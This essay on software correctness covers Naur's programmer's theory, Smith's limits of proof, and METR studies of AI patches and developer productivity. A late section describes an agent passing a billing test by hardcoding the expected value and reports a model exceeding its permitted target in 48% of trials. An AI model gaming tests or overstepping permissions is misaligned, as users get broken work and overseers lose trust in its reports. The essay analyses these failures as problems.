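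## Software engineering and experience of the world

Contest programming is similar to proving a given theorem. The problem statement defines the input and the required output, and a set of tests determines whether a program is right. Software for people starts with someone who wants something but may not have worked out exactly what. The programmer has to decide what the program should do, fit it into code that other people maintain, and change it when users' needs change. Running the program at any stage can show what it does, but not whether that is what people need.

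### A bill that passes its tests

Suppose a storage company's contract sets a price of "10 cents per unit up to 1,000 units a month and 8 cents per unit above 1,000". A coding agent reads the contract and writes a routine that returns the bill in cents:

```
def monthly_bill(units):
    if units <= 1000:
        return 10 * units
    return 8 * units
```

The agent also writes three tests, which require a bill of $50 for 500 units, $100 for 1,000 and $120 for 1,500. The routine passes them all. But the company and its customers meant the lower price to apply only to the units above 1,000. A customer who uses 1,500 units owes $100 for the first 1,000 and $40 for the rest, for a total of $140.

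The tests miss the mistake because the agent based them on the same reading of the contract. A formal proof could miss it too, since it could show that the routine charges 8 cents for every unit whenever usage exceeds 1,000, as the mistaken specification requires.

A model with no experience beyond text might still suspect a problem if it has read about pricing, because under this routine 1,000 units cost $100 and 1,001 units cost $80.08. The lower total isn't conclusive, because some real contracts discount the whole amount. Checking an old invoice for 1,500 units or asking whoever negotiated the contract would settle the question. Using the routine might take much longer to reveal the error, since customers who are undercharged by $20 have little reason to complain.

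### Naur on the programmer's theory

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that much of what a programmer needs to know in such cases is never written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge, which he called a theory, and that the code and its documentation are secondary.

Naur took this use of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics must know that force equals mass times acceleration, but must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognise other cases like them.

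A programmer's theory concerns how a program deals with some activity in the world. According to Naur, it goes beyond the documentation because the programmer can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the activity, justify how the program is written, and see how to change it when the activity changes. A programmer with a theory of the billing system could connect each line to a clause of the contract. If the company began giving customers credit for days when the service failed, they would know whether to subtract that credit before or after calculating the price.

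Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a compiler, and another wanted to extend it to cover a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, the full documentation and long written discussions of the design. It still proposed several major additions that ignored features the documentation described at length and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The original programmers saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Later, other programmers took over the new compiler without the original group's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

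The other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults using the annotated code and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the sites where it was installed had guidance and documentation but regularly misunderstood the documentation.

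To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur held that no set of rules can define such similarities, just as none can define what makes two faces or two tunes alike. He concluded that a new team cannot recover a program's theory from documentation alone, however good, and should learn it by working alongside people who have it.

The two examples show that documentation was not enough for particular groups of programmers, but two anecdotes cannot establish that it is never enough. The comparison with faces is also weaker now, because neural networks recognise faces although nobody has written down rules for doing so. If a programmer's theory consists of similarities that nobody can state, a system might still learn them from examples.

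Besides documentation, a coding agent can read every past change to a program and the discussions in which people accepted or rejected each change. These records show many of the judgements that Naur had in mind, though often without the reasons. An agent could also learn through supervised practice, the method Naur preferred, and would then get feedback from both an interpreter and people who know the program.

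### Smith on proofs and the world

Naur was concerned with what programmers know. In the same year, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith asked what a proof about a program can guarantee. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar had detected its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not foreseen. The officials who assessed the threat considered an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

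Smith's argument depends on a distinction between a program, a model and the world. Before writing a program, designers decide which features of a situation matter. A system that calculates drug doses might include the patient's weight and leave out their taste in music. These choices make up the model. The designers then write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. Because the proof compares two descriptions that share a model, Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

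One thing such a proof can miss is a specification that does not express what its writer wanted. Smith imagines a program for splitting a number C into factors, with this specification:

given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C

Someone proves that a factoring program meets its specification, then enters 14 and expects 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which the specification allows. The specification's writer adds that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Mathematicians have the same difficulty stating exactly what they mean when they translate a theorem into Lean.

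The model may also leave out something important. A specification for the warning system would have used the designers' model, which did not include reflections from the moon, so a proof that the system met the specification would probably not have revealed the problem. The software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later attributed virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, as egdaylight notes in a blog post on Smith's paper.

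Designers cannot list everything that matters. Smith considers a contract for a refrigerator that specifies its temperature, volume, power consumption and cost. A supplier could satisfy it with a machine that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer could also put a running toaster inside and complain that the temperature was wrong. People usually fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked. Language models are trained on a lot of text about refrigerators and would probably anticipate many of these cases, but they could still miss one that causes an accident.

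Simulation has the same problem, because designers build the simulator from a model too. A simulated sky without a moon would not have triggered the false alarm. Smith thought the main reason to trust a program is that it has worked reliably where people use it, with some room for it to fail.

This argument applies to people as well as machines. Smith says that all reasoning, including human reasoning, uses partial models, so nobody can guarantee that a model is adequate. But people can notice when events don't fit the model, as the officials did in 1960. A coding agent might learn to do the same if it gets information about what happens after its program goes into use.

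### When a specification is enough

For some properties of software, the specification is unlikely to miss the purpose. For example, hardly anyone wants a program to make memory errors, which means reading or writing memory it should not use, whatever the program is for. A system could therefore prove the absence of these errors without knowing the program's users or their plans.

Smith also pointed out that verification worked only for programs of up to several hundred lines. Lean has since accepted AI-written proofs millions of lines long, so length alone is probably less of an obstacle now.

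A proof of memory safety would still depend on a model of the program's inputs and hardware. If the proof covered only inputs up to a certain size, a larger input could cause an error, and a faulty chip could behave in ways the proof does not cover. A memory-safe billing routine can also charge the wrong amount. Proof checking is enough when people agree on a property and can define it precisely, and memory safety comes much closer to this than a fair bill does.

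### Patches that maintainers would reject

Open-source projects allow a direct comparison between passing tests and satisfying people who know the program. Contributors propose a set of changes, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

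The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR used this figure to adjust for differences of opinion among maintainers. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the models' scores based on maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores based on the tests.

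Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which is closer to what went wrong with Naur's compiler. Awkward patches may do no visible harm individually, but they can make a program very hard to change as they accumulate.

METR does not conclude that the models lacked the necessary ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback from a maintainer, whereas human contributors usually revise their work. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The models also had some help, because the maintainers ignored missing tests they would normally expect a contributor to write.

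### Longer and less precisely specified work

METR also compares models by their time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person five hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but that models did much worse on "messier", less structured tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that models perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

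Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

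Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's tests to longer and more open-ended work. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work and models from a year earlier as "clearly below" it. Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than real usefulness. Judgement is therefore still a weakness in these models, but it has improved within a year.

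Companies see a similar difference in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because the extrapolation converts scores on other benchmarks into time horizons, and internal tasks may also be harder for ordinary reasons, such as larger programs. Still, a difference this large suggests that success on well-defined tasks poorly predicts success on work that colleagues assign one another.

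Benchmarks for such work are difficult to build. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the task description did not mention, and others accepted incomplete work. Experienced engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, and the best model failed only 144 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

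OpenAI traces these faults to how the original software was developed. Maintainers and contributors had often discussed a change at length, and the final tests reflected what they agreed on. Because the benchmark kept those tests without much of the discussion, a model that fails such a task may be missing information that the human programmer got by asking.

### Developers working with AI

Studies of developers at work come closer to measuring usefulness. METR (2026) paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second experiment, which began that August, tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates from the second experiment are compatible with no effect.

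The second experiment probably underestimates the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

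Later models seem to help much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

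Developers can work faster with a model even if it lacks a programmer's theory in Naur's sense, because they can supply the theory themselves by choosing the task, explaining the program's purpose and rejecting changes that don't fit. The experiments measure what people and models achieve together, so they provide only limited evidence of what the models understand.

### Agents that satisfy the test and miss the purpose

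Suppose someone adds a correct test to the billing routine, requiring $140 for 1,500 units, and asks an agent to make it pass. The agent could correct the calculation, change the expected amount in the test, or add a line that returns $140 whenever usage is exactly 1,500. The correction and the added line earn the same pass/fail reward unless another test distinguishes them. The original misreading involved confusion about the contract, but a model might add this line to pass the test even if it knows what the user wants.

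Even two models from the same developer can differ greatly in how often they overstep their permissions. On a test of difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it was allowed to work on in 48% of cases when the usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Going beyond permission differs from tampering with a test, but in both cases the model pursues a task in a way the user did not want.

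The difference between the two rates suggests that how often models behave this way depends on how developers design the rewards and what else they train the models to do. If training on text and automatic checks inevitably produced this behaviour, both rates should be high. The comparison comes from one developer's test of its own models.

A low rate of cheating is not evidence that an agent fully understands the purpose of its code. An agent that never tampers with a test could still write the first, faulty version of the billing routine in good faith. To avoid that error, it needs information about what the contract's writers meant.

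### Sorting tasks by the experience they need

What a system needs to experience depends largely on what determines success.

| What determines success | Example | Experience that seems necessary | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Winning at chess, proving a formal statement | Practice under the rules | Self-play, a proof checker |
| Tests | Solving a contest problem | Seeing what programs do | Execution traces, an interpreter |
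| Users | Building a note-taking app | What people want and where they get stuck | Support records, conversations, live use |
| Hardware | Controlling a heating system | How sensors and machines behave | Sensor logs, physical simulators, trials |
| Organisations | Building a billing system | How people apply agreements and make decisions | Invoices, past discussions, work with staff |

Playing games and writing formal proofs require no experience of anything outside the rules. KataGo's losses show that practice under the rules may still leave gaps, but those gaps are in experience of unusual Go positions, which software can generate.

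An interpreter and thorough tests supply nearly all the knowledge a system needs for contest programming. A contest problem may describe trucks or hospitals, but the program only has to handle the inputs and outputs in the problem statement, so experience of real trucks would help only if the description were unclear. Text can supply much of the same knowledge, and records of execution can add to it, as they did for Code World Model.

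Software for users depends on facts about people. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code as Agent Harness*, a survey of systems that act through code, that human intent and the physical state of the world are not themselves code, although a program can record or estimate parts of them. Support requests and recordings of people using earlier software contain a lot of this information. Simulated users are less reliable, because a language model playing the customer may misread the contract in the same way as the model that wrote the bill. Real users can correct such a mistake if they notice it and have a reason to report it.

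Smith's problem arises directly in software that controls hardware. A heating program may follow its rules perfectly while a sensor above a radiator gives a warm reading in a cold room. A system trained on logs from many buildings could learn to recognize signs of this error, and engineers who know about badly placed sensors could include them in a physical simulator. Neither the logs nor the simulator is certain to include a fault that nobody has met before. Trials on the actual equipment can reveal such a fault, but they risk damage or injury.

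Agents can learn more from a simulator built from records than its designers put in by hand. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software environments. The resulting models predict what an environment will return when an agent issues a command. Developers can instruct them to create rare situations, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. Agents trained in these simulations improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

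This is good evidence that a system does not need to encounter every difficulty in live use. It does not refute Smith, because the recordings came from real environments and the researchers checked the predictions against real results. The simulator can combine familiar events in new ways, but it might wrongly predict what an unfamiliar system would do, and an agent trained on that prediction would learn the mistake.

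Organisations depend heavily on knowledge that people have not written down in one place. The billing agent might find the contract in one file, an exception in an email and the usual interpretation only in old invoices. An agent with access to all three could do better than a new employee who had read only the contract. Some practices leave no record, and the agent would have to ask someone about them. The answer could be enough even if it never changed the model's weights, so a system that lacks experience of an organisation can sometimes rely on someone else's.

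Silver and Sutton would object that a system that relies on what people already know is limited to that knowledge. The objection is strongest for new products. Naur observed that using a program gives people ideas for what else it should do. They may not know what they want until they have tried an early version, and their work may change because of it. Records from before the release can't contain their reactions, and a simulator can only predict them. Someone has to use the program, but an agent could learn from that person's report without using it.
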